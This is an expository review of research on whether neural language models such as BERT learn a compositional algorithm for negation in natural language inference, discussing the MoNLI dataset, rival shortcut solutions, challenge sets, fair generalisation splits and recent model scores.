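# Do neural language models learn compositional algorithms? Evidence from challenge sets, generalisation tests, probes and interventions

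## The question, the target algorithm and the rival solutions

A neural language model is a computer program that processes text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Its rules come from training, which adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones, rather than from a programmer. A model trained this way can answer many questions correctly without anyone knowing how it does so. It may have learned an algorithm, a fixed series of steps that works on any input of the right kind, or it may have learned shortcuts that happen to give the same answers on the questions tried so far. Researchers are still working on how to tell the two apart. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), a study of negation, starts from the observation that a correct label does not show how a model arrived at it.

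Whether a model has learned an algorithm or a shortcut matters on unfamiliar input, where the algorithm still applies but the shortcut fails if the coincidence behind it no longer holds. To study the difference, researchers need a task whose algorithm is small and fully known. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) uses a four-line algorithm for how the word "not" changes which sentences follow from which. The algorithm is short enough that researchers can work out exactly what a model following it would answer, and what a model doing something else would answer instead.

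### Inference, word meaning and "not"

The task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Most NLI datasets allow three answers: entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (the premise rules it out) and neutral (the premise leaves it open). "Follows" is meant fairly strictly. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) told their annotators to choose entailment when the hypothesis is true in any situation that the premise describes.

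Some inferences depend on the lexical relation between two words. Dancing is a kind of moving, so "dance" is the more specific word (the hyponym) and "move" is the more general one (the hypernym). If Ann dances, then she moves, but her moving does not imply that she dances. Adding "not" reverses the inference. If Ann does not move, then she does not dance, but if she does not dance, she may still move in some other way.

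Semanticists borrow the term *monotonicity* from calculus, where an increasing function keeps the order of its inputs and a decreasing one reverses it. If p(x) is a sentence with a gap x, and every *a* is a *b*, then the context p is upward monotone when p(a) entails p(b) and downward monotone when p(b) entails p(a). In *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) use this definition to define a class of NLI problems in which the label depends only on the monotonicity of the context and the relation between the words that fill the gap.

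Besides "not", the downward operators that Yanaka and colleagues list include "few", "never", "without", "hardly", "deny" and "if". "Every" is downward monotone in its first argument and upward monotone in its second, so "every person bought a movie ticket" entails "every young person bought a ticket", which narrows "person" and widens "movie ticket". Two reversals cancel out. In "not all new workers joined for a dinner", "workers" is in the scope of both "all" and "not", so the sentence entails "not all workers joined for a dinner".

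The general theory of such inferences is natural logic, which works directly on sentences instead of translating them into formulas first. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) follows the version that Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning published in 2009. The system turns the premise into the hypothesis through a series of edits. For each edit, it finds the relation between the old and new words and projects that relation through the context, where a negation reverses the direction of entailment. It then composes the results into one relation between the sentences. For instance, replacing "sports" with "table-tennis" goes from general to specific, which on its own is reverse entailment, because the new word entails the old one. Inside a negation this becomes forward entailment. The other edits contribute two equivalences, which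 don't change the relation when composed with it, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

### MoNLI and INFER

Geiger and colleagues reduced natural logic to one edit and one operator. They built their test set, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), from SNLI, a large and widely used NLI corpus. They drew a premise or hypothesis at random from SNLI's training data, picked a noun in it and looked the noun up in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by relations such as "is a kind of". Any more general or more specific word was a candidate to replace the noun if it also occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence was grammatical and coherent. They did this by hand, dropped examples that sounded unnatural and corrected spelling and grammar mistakes inherited from SNLI.

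Each replacement gives two examples. One SNLI sentence is "The three children are not holding plants." WordNet lists "flowers" as a hyponym of "plants", so the replacement produces "The three children are not holding flowers." The label is entailment when the plants sentence is the premise and neutral when the flowers sentence is, since children without flowers could be holding ferns. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the two labels. Because every pair of sentences appears in both directions, exactly half of the labels are entailment and half are neutral, and none are contradiction.

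The set has 2,678 examples. In 1,202 of them (NMoNLI), the swapped word is within the scope of "not". In the other 1,476 (PMoNLI), no downward operator affects it. The data files published by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) also list the two swapped words in each example and their distance in WordNet.

The target algorithm, INFER, restates the way the dataset was put together as a procedure:

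1. Find the lexical relation between the two swapped words and store it in a variable, *lexrel*.
2. Check whether the example contains "not".
3. If it does, return the reverse of *lexrel*.
4. If it does not, return *lexrel* unchanged.

The variable is "forward" when the premise has the more specific word and "reverse" when the premise has the more general one. The output takes the same two values, but they describe the relation between the whole sentences. It is "forward" when the premise entails the hypothesis, and "reverse" when the hypothesis entails the premise but not the other way round, in which case the label is neutral.

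*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from the dataset beside the algorithm. From "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" to "a man is talking to someone in a car", *lexrel* is forward and there is no "not", so the answer is entailment. Swapping the sentences changes *lexrel* to reverse, so the answer is neutral. From "the people are not playing sitars" to "the people are not playing instruments", *lexrel* is again forward, but "not" reverses it, so the answer is neutral. Swapping these sentences changes *lexrel* to reverse, which "not" turns into forward, so the answer is entailment. The 2023 version of the program also stores whether "not" is present in a separate variable, *neg*, which gives researchers a second variable to look for inside a network.

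The answer depends on both inputs together. Let *r* be 1 if the premise word is the more specific one and 0 otherwise, and let *n* be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. The label is entailment exactly when *r* and *n* differ, which is the exclusive-or function. Knowing *n* alone doesn't help predict the label on MoNLI, because half the examples with "not" are entailments and so are half of those without. Knowing *r* alone helps little, because adding "not" reverses the label for either value of *r*.

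A model also cannot solve the task by weighting the two inputs separately and adding the results. Suppose it gave *r* a weight *a* and *n* a weight *b*, and answered "entailment" whenever the total exceeded a threshold *t*. The two entailment cases require *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. The neutral case with both inputs at 0 requires *t* ≥ 0, and the neutral case with both at 1 requires *a* + *b* ≤ *t*. The first two conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* ≥ 0, so no choice of weights works. The model must therefore let one input change the effect of the other, as INFER does in its third line.

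INFER is correct for MoNLI but too simple for English in general. It only checks whether "not" occurs, so it would go wrong on "the man who is not tall is holding flowers", where the negation doesn't affect "flowers". It also can't handle "every" or a double reversal. This narrowness makes it a convenient target for an experiment.

### One function, several ways to compute it

Other procedures could produce MoNLI's labels too. The standard way to separate what a system computes from how it computes it comes from the vision scientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982) uses the example of a supermarket cash register. The register does addition, and some facts about addition hold however the machine works, such as that the order of the goods doesn't change the bill. How the register adds is a separate question. It needs a notation for numbers, such as Arabic or binary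 numerals, and an algorithm, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. Even with the notation fixed, there are often several possible algorithms. The physical device is a third matter. Marr mentions a machine built of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran the standard algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

Geiger and colleagues pose their question at Marr's middle level, the level of algorithms. MoNLI's labels define the function, INFER is one algorithm for computing it, and a trained network is the device that may or may not run that algorithm. Marr also points out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. Tests based only on a model's answers depend on these differences to tell algorithms apart.

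A rival solution is any way of getting some or all of the right answers without computing INFER. Four rival solutions matter for the experiments.

A model that ignores "not" finds the lexical relation and returns it unchanged. Models trained on general NLI data tend to do this. Rozanova and colleagues, summarising earlier tests, report that such models treat every context as upward monotone, and so reliably predict the opposite of the correct label in downward monotone contexts.

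*Always reversing.* The model returns the reverse of the lexical relation whether or not "not" is present. A model trained only on negated sentences could follow this rule without making any training errors. In a partial precedent, Yanaka and colleagues trained a model on sets of 5,000 examples with different proportions of upward and downward inferences. Once downward examples made up more than half of the set, the model became more accurate on downward inferences than on upward ones, and its performance on upward inferences kept falling as the proportion rose. The experiment shows a model following the majority direction of its training data, but it does not isolate this exact rule because the examples involve many operators besides "not".

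A model that memorises keeps a table of answers, with one entry for each ordered pair of words with "not" and another for the pair without it. It never determines which word is more general. Geiger and colleagues note that such a model would pass an ordinary test on new sentences as long as all the word pairs had appeared in training.

One rival solution is a patchwork, in which the model has different rules for different parts of the vocabulary. For example, it might answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains "instruments" and "not". This rule works when the hypothesis mentions sitars, guitars or any other instrument, but fails when the hypothesis has a more general word such as "objects". Language models use this type of solution for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced simple sums through several large models and found sparse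 sets of neurons that each implement a crude rule, for example by activating when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. Together, these rules explained most of the models' accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Whether models handle inference with "not" the same way needs separate testing.

With "flowers" and "plants" as the swapped words, the solutions give these answers:

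| Solution | flowers → plants | plants → flowers | not flowers → not plants | not plants → not flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFER (correct) | entailment | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| Ignoring "not" | entailment | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| Always reversing | neutral | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| Memorising, if the table has the entry | entailment | neutral | neutral | entailment |
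| Memorising, if it does not | no fixed answer | no fixed answer | no fixed answer | no fixed answer |
| Patchwork, where the local rules fit | entailment | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| Patchwork, where they do not | depends on the rule | depends on the rule | depends on the rule | depends on the rule |

Ignoring "not" and always reversing each give different answers from INFER on some examples, so a test that includes those examples can detect them. On the whole of MoNLI, ignoring "not" would score 55 per cent, because it gets all of PMoNLI right and all of NMoNLI wrong. Always reversing would do the opposite and score 45 per cent. A model using either rule would be indistinguishable from one that computes INFER if it were tested only on the part of the data that the rule gets right.

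Memorising and patchwork are harder to rule out because either can compute the same function as INFER on all 2,678 examples with a different algorithm. This is plausible, since the set contains only 69 distinct hyponyms. Evidence to distinguish them from INFER therefore has to come from words the model has not met in this role, or from inside the network.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

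An older dispute concerns what an algorithm has that a memorised table lacks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the day could not explain human thought. Their premise is that understanding is systematic: anyone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might understand only one of them, since any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. The obvious explanation for systematicity is that the two sentences consist of the same parts, and that each part contributes the same meaning to both. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend this to thought. They argue that if anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, the mental representations behind the two thoughts must share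 their parts too, and so must have internal structure.

The argument depends mainly on that last step, an inference to the best available explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that there seems to be no other. They also allow that a network could implement a system of structured symbols. In that case, they hold, the symbol system would be the theory of the mind and the network a detail of its implementation.

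They concede that the phrase-book picture fits how people learn vocabulary, because a person can know the word "cat" and have no idea what a deciduous conifer is. This matters for MoNLI because the fact that flowers are plants must also be learned on its own, so a model can legitimately store it. INFER requires only that the model use the same stored fact with and without "not". It has one fact and a rule, whereas the memorising rival has two unrelated entries. This distinction can be unclear in practice. In the BERT model that Geiger and colleagues studied in 2023, what seemed to be a stored lexical relation turned out to break down into the identities of the two words.

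Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is regular recombination in a model's answers, from representational systematicity, which is regular structure in its internal states. They observe that most benchmarks measure behavioural systematicity, although their designers present them as responses to a challenge about representational systematicity.

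Experiments in psychology show that behaviour can be misleading evidence about the representations behind it. To test whether animals grasp "same" and "different", experimenters showed them a pair of items and had them choose another pair with the same relation. Some animals succeeded by responding to how varied the items were, without reasoning about relations. Conversely, a child who has a capacity may fail to show it because of distraction or lack of interest. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers need to inspect the representations as well as test behaviour. On MoNLI, a model would show behavioural systematicity by correctly labelling examples with new words, and representational systematicity by having a value for *lexrel* somewhere in the network that plays the same role in negated and plain sentences.

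### Where an algorithm could sit in a transformer

Geiger and colleagues examined the inner workings of BERT, a language model that is a transformer, like most of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT takes an NLI example as one sequence: an opening marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and another separator. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the others, so "not" can affect the vector for "flowers" a few words later. BERT computes its answer from the opening marker's vector in the last layer.

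BERT gains its general knowledge of language by guessing hidden words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's existing weights through a further, shorter round of training on labelled examples of one task.

The example about the children and their plants has 19 tokens, counting each word and full stop as one. BERT's 12 layers produce 228 vectors for it, or about 175,000 numbers, none of them labelled. If BERT computes INFER, some of these vectors hold the value of *lexrel* and later ones are computed from it, whereas if it has memorised its answers, none of them need hold that value.

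Four methods help decide between these possibilities, two behavioural and two structural. A challenge set consists of test examples that isolate one phenomenon that is rare in ordinary test data. Used this way, MoNLI exposes a model that ignores "not". A systematic generalisation test splits the training and test data so that the model must recombine known parts in new ways. For instance, the test words can be kept out of every negated training sentence, so that a memorised table would have no entries for them under negation. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as *lexrel*, from the model's internal vectors. An interchange intervention replaces a vector computed on one input with the vector from the same place on another input, to test whether the model's answer changes as INFER's would if *lexrel* took its value from the other example.

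## Challenge sets

A model can do well on SNLI's own test examples even if it mishandles "not", because very few of them depend on that word. A challenge set supplies more examples that do. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed such sets, which they call diagnostic datasets, and describe them as a way to find out where a model struggles rather than another way to rank models.

### Changing one factor

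To trace a failure to a single cause, the designer has to keep everything else as it was in training. MoNLI takes its material from SNLI's training data, so its vocabulary and kinds of sentence are not new to a model trained on SNLI. PMoNLI works as a control. If a model fails on both halves of MoNLI, it may not have learned, for example, that flowers are plants. If it succeeds on PMoNLI and fails on NMoNLI, it has learned how the words are related, and "not" is the likely cause of the failure. Geiger and colleagues avoid the word "adversarial" for their set because they built it to test a phenomenon, not to break any particular model.

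A 2020 study trained four models on SNLI alone and tested them on MoNLI. The models were CBOW, which adds up a sentence's word vectors and so loses their order; a BiLSTM, which reads each sentence word by word in both directions; ESIM, which also aligns the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis; and BERT. The last column below, calculated from the PMoNLI score, gives the NMoNLI score a model would get if it knew the words equally well in both halves of MoNLI and ignored "not".

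| Model | SNLI (%) | PMoNLI (%) | NMoNLI (%) | NMoNLI if it ignored "not" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 35.4 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 26.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 13.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

With two equally common labels, a model would score about 50 per cent if it guessed, always answered "neutral", could not tell which word was more general, or responded to "not" at random. BERT's 2.2 per cent rules out all of these explanations. Being wrong on nearly every example takes as much information as being right on nearly every example, since inverting BERT's answers would give 97.8 per cent. BERT must therefore have distinguished the more general word in the negated sentences too, whether through a general relation or word by word, and answered as if "not" were absent.

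ESIM fits this rule much less well. It scored 26 points higher than it would have by ignoring "not", so negation probably changed a fair number of its answers. Both models scored below chance, but only BERT's score is close to what this rule predicts.

### Why failure does not show inability

Poor results on negation after training on SNLI do not show that BERT cannot learn what "not" does. Only 38 of the corpus's several hundred thousand examples have negation in both sentences, so a model that ignores negation does almost as well in training. Geiger and colleagues therefore added MNLI, a similar corpus drawn from more varied text. This hardly changed the results, even though about 18,000 MNLI examples (4 per cent) have negation in both sentences.

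Most of those 18,000 examples probably don't teach the reversal, so the result may not be a sign of a deeper limit. A model can be trained on many negated sentences without ever having to reverse a lexical relation. Yanaka and colleagues searched MNLI's training data and found 1,700 problems with "no" or "never" in both sentences, but only 77 downward inferences in total.

A newer experiment supports this explanation. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) gave RoBERTa-large, a bigger and better-trained relative of BERT, extra training on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negative expression. They then trained it on SNLI. Its score on NMoNLI's test portion rose from 6.0 per cent to 21.5 per cent with the most successful version of the extra training, but fell to 4.5 per cent with the version that used the widest mix of expressions.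 Training on examples that require the reversal has a far larger effect. After fine-tuning on part of NMoNLI, the BERT model tested in 2020 scored 90 per cent on negated examples with other words.

### Rules that MoNLI cannot exclude

INFER labels every MoNLI example correctly without using scope, the part of the sentence that a negation affects, and a model could do the same. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models handle scope by expanding each of the 1,202 NMoNLI examples into a set of six, with up to two negations that may or may not affect the swapped word. "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse" contains "not", but "horse" is outside its scope, so the inference is the same as in a sentence without negation. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", the two negations cancel out.

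The table shows how three simple rules would do in each condition, alongside She and colleagues' results for DeBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT. It gives DeBERTa's results after training on three general NLI corpora, and then with MoNLI added.

| Negations | INFER | Reverse if there is exactly one | Ignore negation | DeBERTa, general data (%) | DeBERTa, with MoNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
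| None | right | right | right | 82.0 | 96.2 |
| One, not affecting the word | wrong | wrong | right | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Two, neither affecting it | wrong | right | right | 81.5 | 99.5 |
| Two, both affecting it | wrong | right | right | 91.0 | 8.9 |
| One, affecting it | right | right | wrong | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, one affecting it | right | wrong | wrong | 5.0 | 100.0 |

Counting negations and ignoring them both score 67 per cent overall, but their scores differ across the rows. With general training data, DeBERTa's scores follow the "ignore negation" column. With MoNLI added, they follow none of the three rules and instead fit a fourth, which reverses the lexical relation whenever at least one negation affects the word, even when a second negation should cancel the first. On MoNLI itself, this rule gives the same answers as INFER.

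Average scores also hid this weakness in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that She and colleagues tested with prompts. Its best average was 82 per cent, with a prompt that included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. It scored 89 per cent or more in the four conditions where a model can ignore negation and still answer correctly, but 69 and 43 per cent in the other two.

A second limitation of MoNLI is that "not" is its only downward operator. Yanaka and colleagues built the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED) to cover many more. It has 5,382 pairs: 3,270 downward, 1,820 upward, and 292 with contexts such as "exactly one", where neither direction is valid. Most of the pairs come from crowdworkers, who saw a sentence with one phrase underlined and made that phrase more specific. A program worked out the correct label from the grammar, and three other workers judged each pair independently.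 The researchers kept the 3,354 of 15,339 pairs on which all three agreed with the program, then added reversed pairs and examples from linguistics publications.

A model cannot solve MED with a rule tied to the word "not". BERT trained on MNLI scored 82.7 per cent on MED's upward examples and 22.8 per cent on its downward ones. Many of the hardest problems involved "few", which is downward monotone, unlike "a few". When the researchers replaced "few" with "a few" or deleted it, BERT gave the same answers. MED's examples differ in operator, grammar and type of edit at once, so a failure on MED is harder to attribute to one factor than a failure on NMoNLI.

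Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built the third set, *HELP*, as extra training data rather than as a test. They wanted to know whether models failed on downward inferences for lack of data or because of their architecture. They generated 36,000 monotonicity examples automatically, 21,192 of them downward, but 146 of the 500 pairs they checked by hand were unnatural. Even so, adding HELP to MNLI raised BERT's downward score on MED to 70.3 per cent and lowered its upward score only to 76.0, so missing data is a large part of the explanation for the original failure. HELP can't exclude rival solutions as a test set can, because a model may learn a new shortcut from it.

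### Annotation artefacts

High scores can also mislead if a dataset contains annotation artefacts, which are accidental regularities that let a model predict the correct label without making the inference. SNLI and MNLI have such artefacts. Crowdworkers wrote their hypotheses freely, and several studies in 2018 found that a model could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone.

The usual control is to train a model without the premises and see how much of its score remains. Training on hypotheses alone lowered BERT's overall accuracy on MED from 44.7 to 24.4 per cent when the training data was MNLI, and from 71.6 to 41.1 per cent when it also included HELP. Yanaka and colleagues concluded that hypotheses alone are not enough to solve MED. They had also limited the opportunity for artefacts by letting workers rewrite only the underlined phrase.

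MoNLI uses each sentence pair in both directions, which balances the labels, but a model could still learn to predict some labels from the hypothesis alone. If "sitars" is always the more specific of the two words, for example, a negated hypothesis containing "sitars" is always entailed. Keeping the test words out of the training data blocks this shortcut, but some other regularity may remain. A BERT with no pretraining, and so no prior knowledge of words, still reached 62.3 per cent on unfamiliar words after training on NMoNLI, which Geiger and colleagues took as a sign of statistical artefacts in their data.

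MoNLI does remove one shortcut that shows up clearly in MED, which is to judge entailment by sentence length. Each MoNLI example replaces a single word, so the length barely changes. MED also has examples that add or remove a phrase with "and" or "or". In upward contexts, BERT trained on MNLI got 94.3 per cent of the examples with "and" right but only 4.2 per cent of those with "or". In downward contexts the order reversed, with 24.5 per cent for "and" and 80.4 per cent for "or". All four figures fit one crude rule, that a sentence entails shorter versions of itself but not longer ones. A model following this rule would wrongly reject the inference from "every man sang" to "every man sang or danced", because the hypothesis is longer.

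Tests that prompt models for answers also need to control for a fixed preference for "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and used the lower of the two as its score, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only nine of the 29 did better than chance. Asking whether a conclusion is "incorrect" rather than "not correct" could change accuracy by as much as 64 points, although the two questions mean the same thing.

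### Scores from 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, Tan and Blanco published the newest results on NMoNLI and ScoNe, testing three small chat-style models without worked examples. For NMoNLI, they introduced the task as a reasoning exam, told the model to assume the premise, and then asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true", allowing only yes or no. Llama 3.2 1B scored 43.5 per cent on NMoNLI and 49.2 on ScoNe, Llama 3.2 3B scored 48.5 and 53.4, and Qwen2 0.5B scored 49.5 and 50.0.

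These scores are much higher than BERT's 2.2 per cent but less informative. The NMoNLI test portion has 200 examples, so none of the three scores is clearly different from guessing, and a model that always answered "no" would do as well. The older type of model still fails as BERT did. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, both got 6.0 per cent on NMoNLI. On ScoNe they got 62.8 and 64.4 per cent, close to the 67 per cent a model would get by ignoring negation.

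The strongest recent scores are on a similar but easier task. In November 2026, Doan and colleagues gave models three assumptions (such as "John did not visit PlaceA") and a claim (such as "John visited PlaceA"), and had them choose T (must be true), F (must be false) or U (cannot be determined). The letter with the highest probability counted as the model's answer. Qwen3-8B was right 98.9 per cent of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4 per cent. Adding or removing "not" in an irrelevant assumption left Qwen3-8B's answer unchanged in 98.9 per cent of cases, so it was not just counting negations. Of seven models, these two and Gemma 3 12B exceeded 85 per cent on all three of the study's tests. However, each assumption describes either the same event as the claim or a different one, never a more general or more specific version of it. A model can therefore succeed without reversing a lexical relation,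 the step that makes NMoNLI difficult.

Recognising scope is a separate skill that ScoNe requires, and models' measured success at it depends heavily on the test format. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B ten worked examples and had it mark the scope of a negation in a new sentence. It was right 76.0 per cent of the time when it had to copy out the words in the scope, 69.8 per cent when it had to put brackets around them, and 32.6 per cent when it had to give only the last word. It never succeeded when it had to label every token with 0 or 1. A model that can copy out the scope has the information it needs to name the last word, so the lower scores partly reflect trouble with the format. Similarly, She et al. (2023) found that InstructGPT did poorly on ScoNe's inference questions but was right at least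 92 per cent of the time when completing short stories that depended on the same distinctions.

Few results exist for larger models. In *LangProBe*, Tan, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on ScoNe, among other tasks, but they compared prompting methods by cost and overall score. Overall scores don't show whether the errors fall in the two conditions where ignoring negation gives the wrong answer. There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of 2026 on NMoNLI or on ScoNe's separate conditions, and no result from 2025 or 2026 for a large language model on MED. The near-chance scores of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 don't indicate how newer, larger models would do, because the versions tested date from 2024 and have at most three billion parameters.

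## Systematic generalisation tests

Training a model on some negated examples and testing it on others can show whether it can learn what "not" does, but a model might pass by memorising. To guard against this, the designer of a systematic generalisation test picks a rival solution, such as memorising, works out what training data that solution would need to succeed, and reserves that data for the test.

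### Why a random split is not enough

A model that memorises instead of learning a compositional algorithm stores one answer for each ordered pair of words under "not". Suppose four negated examples change "plants" to "flowers", and a random sixth of the data is held out for testing.

1. If one of the four lands in the test set, each of the others has about a one-in-six chance of landing there too. All three do so only about once in 200 times, so the training data almost always contain the pair.
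2. In training, the model stores "entailment" for this pair under "not".
3. In the test, it meets the pair in a new sentence, looks up the stored answer and gets it right.

Now suppose the designer splits the data by word, so that every negated example with "plants" or "flowers" as a swapped word goes into the test set. A model that relies on lookup then has no entry for these examples and must guess. INFER still works because it needs only the relation between the two words, which a model can learn from sentences without negation, and the reversal, which it can learn from negated examples with other words.

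The table shows which solutions would pass three possible tests, each following training on negated examples alone.

| Solution | Random split | Disjoint words | Disjoint words, with plain examples added to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFER | passes | passes | passes |
| Memorising | passes | fails | fails |
| Patchwork | passes | fails, unless its rules cover the new words | fails, unless its rules cover the new words |
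| Ignoring "not" | fails | fails | fails |
| Always reversing | passes | passes | fails |

### When a hard split is fair

A model can also fail because its training data fit more than one rule. Suppose every negated training example went from the more specific word to the more general one. All of them would be neutral, so "reverse the relation" and "answer neutral whenever there is a 'not'" would fit the data equally well. If a model then failed on negated examples that went in the other direction, the failure would be due to the data.

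Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, turned this idea into a formal condition. They describe a task as a tree of small functions, each of which takes its inputs from the nodes below it. Their baseline learner stores each function's output for every combination of inputs in the training data, then works up the tree by looking up these outputs. A split is fair if this learner gets the whole task right, which it does whenever the training data include every combination of inputs that each function can receive.

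Their small example has eight formulas of the form "A ⇒ B", where A is true (T) or false (F) and B is a truth value with either a negation sign or a dummy sign (omitted below) that changes nothing. Four of them are enough for training: T ⇒ F, T ⇒ ¬F, F ⇒ ¬T and F ⇒ T. Together, they cover negation and the dummy sign with both truth values, and the arrow with all four pairs of values. To evaluate the unseen formula T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T, gets F, then looks up T ⇒ F and gets F. This only works if the training data also include the value at each intermediate node.

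Even a fair test can be very hard. Four standard networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent on a fair split of artificial sentences with quantifiers, where each example had three possible answers.

To solve MoNLI, a model must learn the lexical relation between two words and how to reverse it under negation. Reversal has two possible inputs, and the negated training examples include both. Those examples do not show the lexical relations of the test words, but Geiger and colleagues argue from the high PMoNLI scores that the models have already learned them. On that basis, Geiger and colleagues call their test hard but fair.

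Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, agree that the 2019 condition is sufficient for a fair test but deny that it is necessary. People can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never seen in that position, and the condition would make it unfair to expect the same of a model. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, uses a looser standard, under which a model should handle every text that can be built from the words and rules in its training data. The 2019 condition is safer for interpreting a failure because it guarantees that at least one simple learner could have succeeded, but the looser standard is closer to what people mean by human-like generalisation.

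### The MoNLI result

Geiger and colleagues divided NMoNLI into 1,002 training examples and 200 test examples with no swapped words in common. They wanted models to learn about negation without losing what they had learned from SNLI, so they used inoculation by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on different amounts of NMoNLI, tried several training settings for each amount, and chose the version with the best average accuracy on SNLI and NMoNLI. The NMoNLI split left no development set, and they made this choice using the two test sets, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

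GloVe, in the table, is a set of ready-made word vectors derived from which words occur together in a large body of text.

| Model | Training before NMoNLI | NMoNLI test (%) | SNLI before (%) | SNLI after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | GloVe, SNLI | 95.5 | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| BiLSTM | GloVe, SNLI | 93.5 | 81.6 | 74.6 |
| ESIM | GloVe, SNLI | 96.2 | 87.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT | BERT pretraining, SNLI | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
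| ESIM | GloVe | 98.0 | – | – |
| BERT | BERT pretraining | 96.7 | – | – |
| ESIM | none | 35.5 | – | – |
| BERT | none | 62.3 | – | – |

All four models passed, so the earlier failures came from gaps in the training data. A table of memorised word pairs would have scored about 50 per cent. In the last four rows, ESIM and BERT did well without any training on SNLI, but not without pretraining, which was their only source of information about the new words in the test.

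Only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI, which makes it look best overall, but it had the lowest score on the new task, NMoNLI, of the four models that started from SNLI.

Geiger and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models compute lexical relations, but called the evidence weak because passing the test does not guarantee that a model has any particular internal structure. The details of the split also give three specific reasons for caution.

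The first is that CBOW passed, although it only adds up word vectors and ignores their order, which is enough for MoNLI. Let *s* be the sum of the vectors for the words that the two sentences share, and *p* and *h* the vectors for the swapped words. The premise is then *s* + *p* and the hypothesis *s* + *h*, so their difference is *p* − *h*. If general words tend to differ from specific ones in a consistent direction, a classifier can get the answer from that difference alone. This could be a good way to find *lexrel*, but it does not involve working out what "not" applies to.

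The test also covers very few words. In their appendix, Geiger and colleagues count the examples by one of the two swapped words, and six words account for all 200 examples. "Dog" accounts for 88 and "building" for 64. A model that got those 152 right and scored at chance on the rest would reach about 88 per cent, close to BERT's 90.0. The concentration may also help to explain the strange scores without pretraining. A model that has not learned what "dog" means may still happen to treat it consistently as the more general or the more specific word, and so get most of the 88 examples right or most of them wrong.

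Finally, every fine-tuning and test example contains "not", so a model that always reversed the lexical relation would score 100 per cent. Examples without negation, as in PMoNLI, would expose such a model, but the results table gives no PMoNLI scores after fine-tuning. BERT's steady SNLI score is indirect evidence against this rule, because a model that began reversing relations in sentences without negation should lose some accuracy on SNLI. How much it would lose depends on how many SNLI labels depend on a lexical relation. ESIM's 31-point fall on SNLI could reflect the rule or more general forgetting. DeBERTa avoided the rule in the ScoNe experiments, where it still did well on examples without negation after training that included MoNLI.

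### What other tests hold out

The MoNLI split holds out words from one environment, the scope of "not". Other tests hold out different things, which makes their scores hard to compare. Hadley proposed a scale for this in 1994, and Vegner and colleagues use it to sort benchmarks:

- *Weak systematicity* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words, provided that each word has already occurred in the same syntactic position. A learner that has met "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should manage "Mary loves John".
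- *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences with embedded clauses, if both the main clause and the embedded one have familiar structures.
- *Strong systematicity* is the ability to handle words in positions that they never occupied in training.

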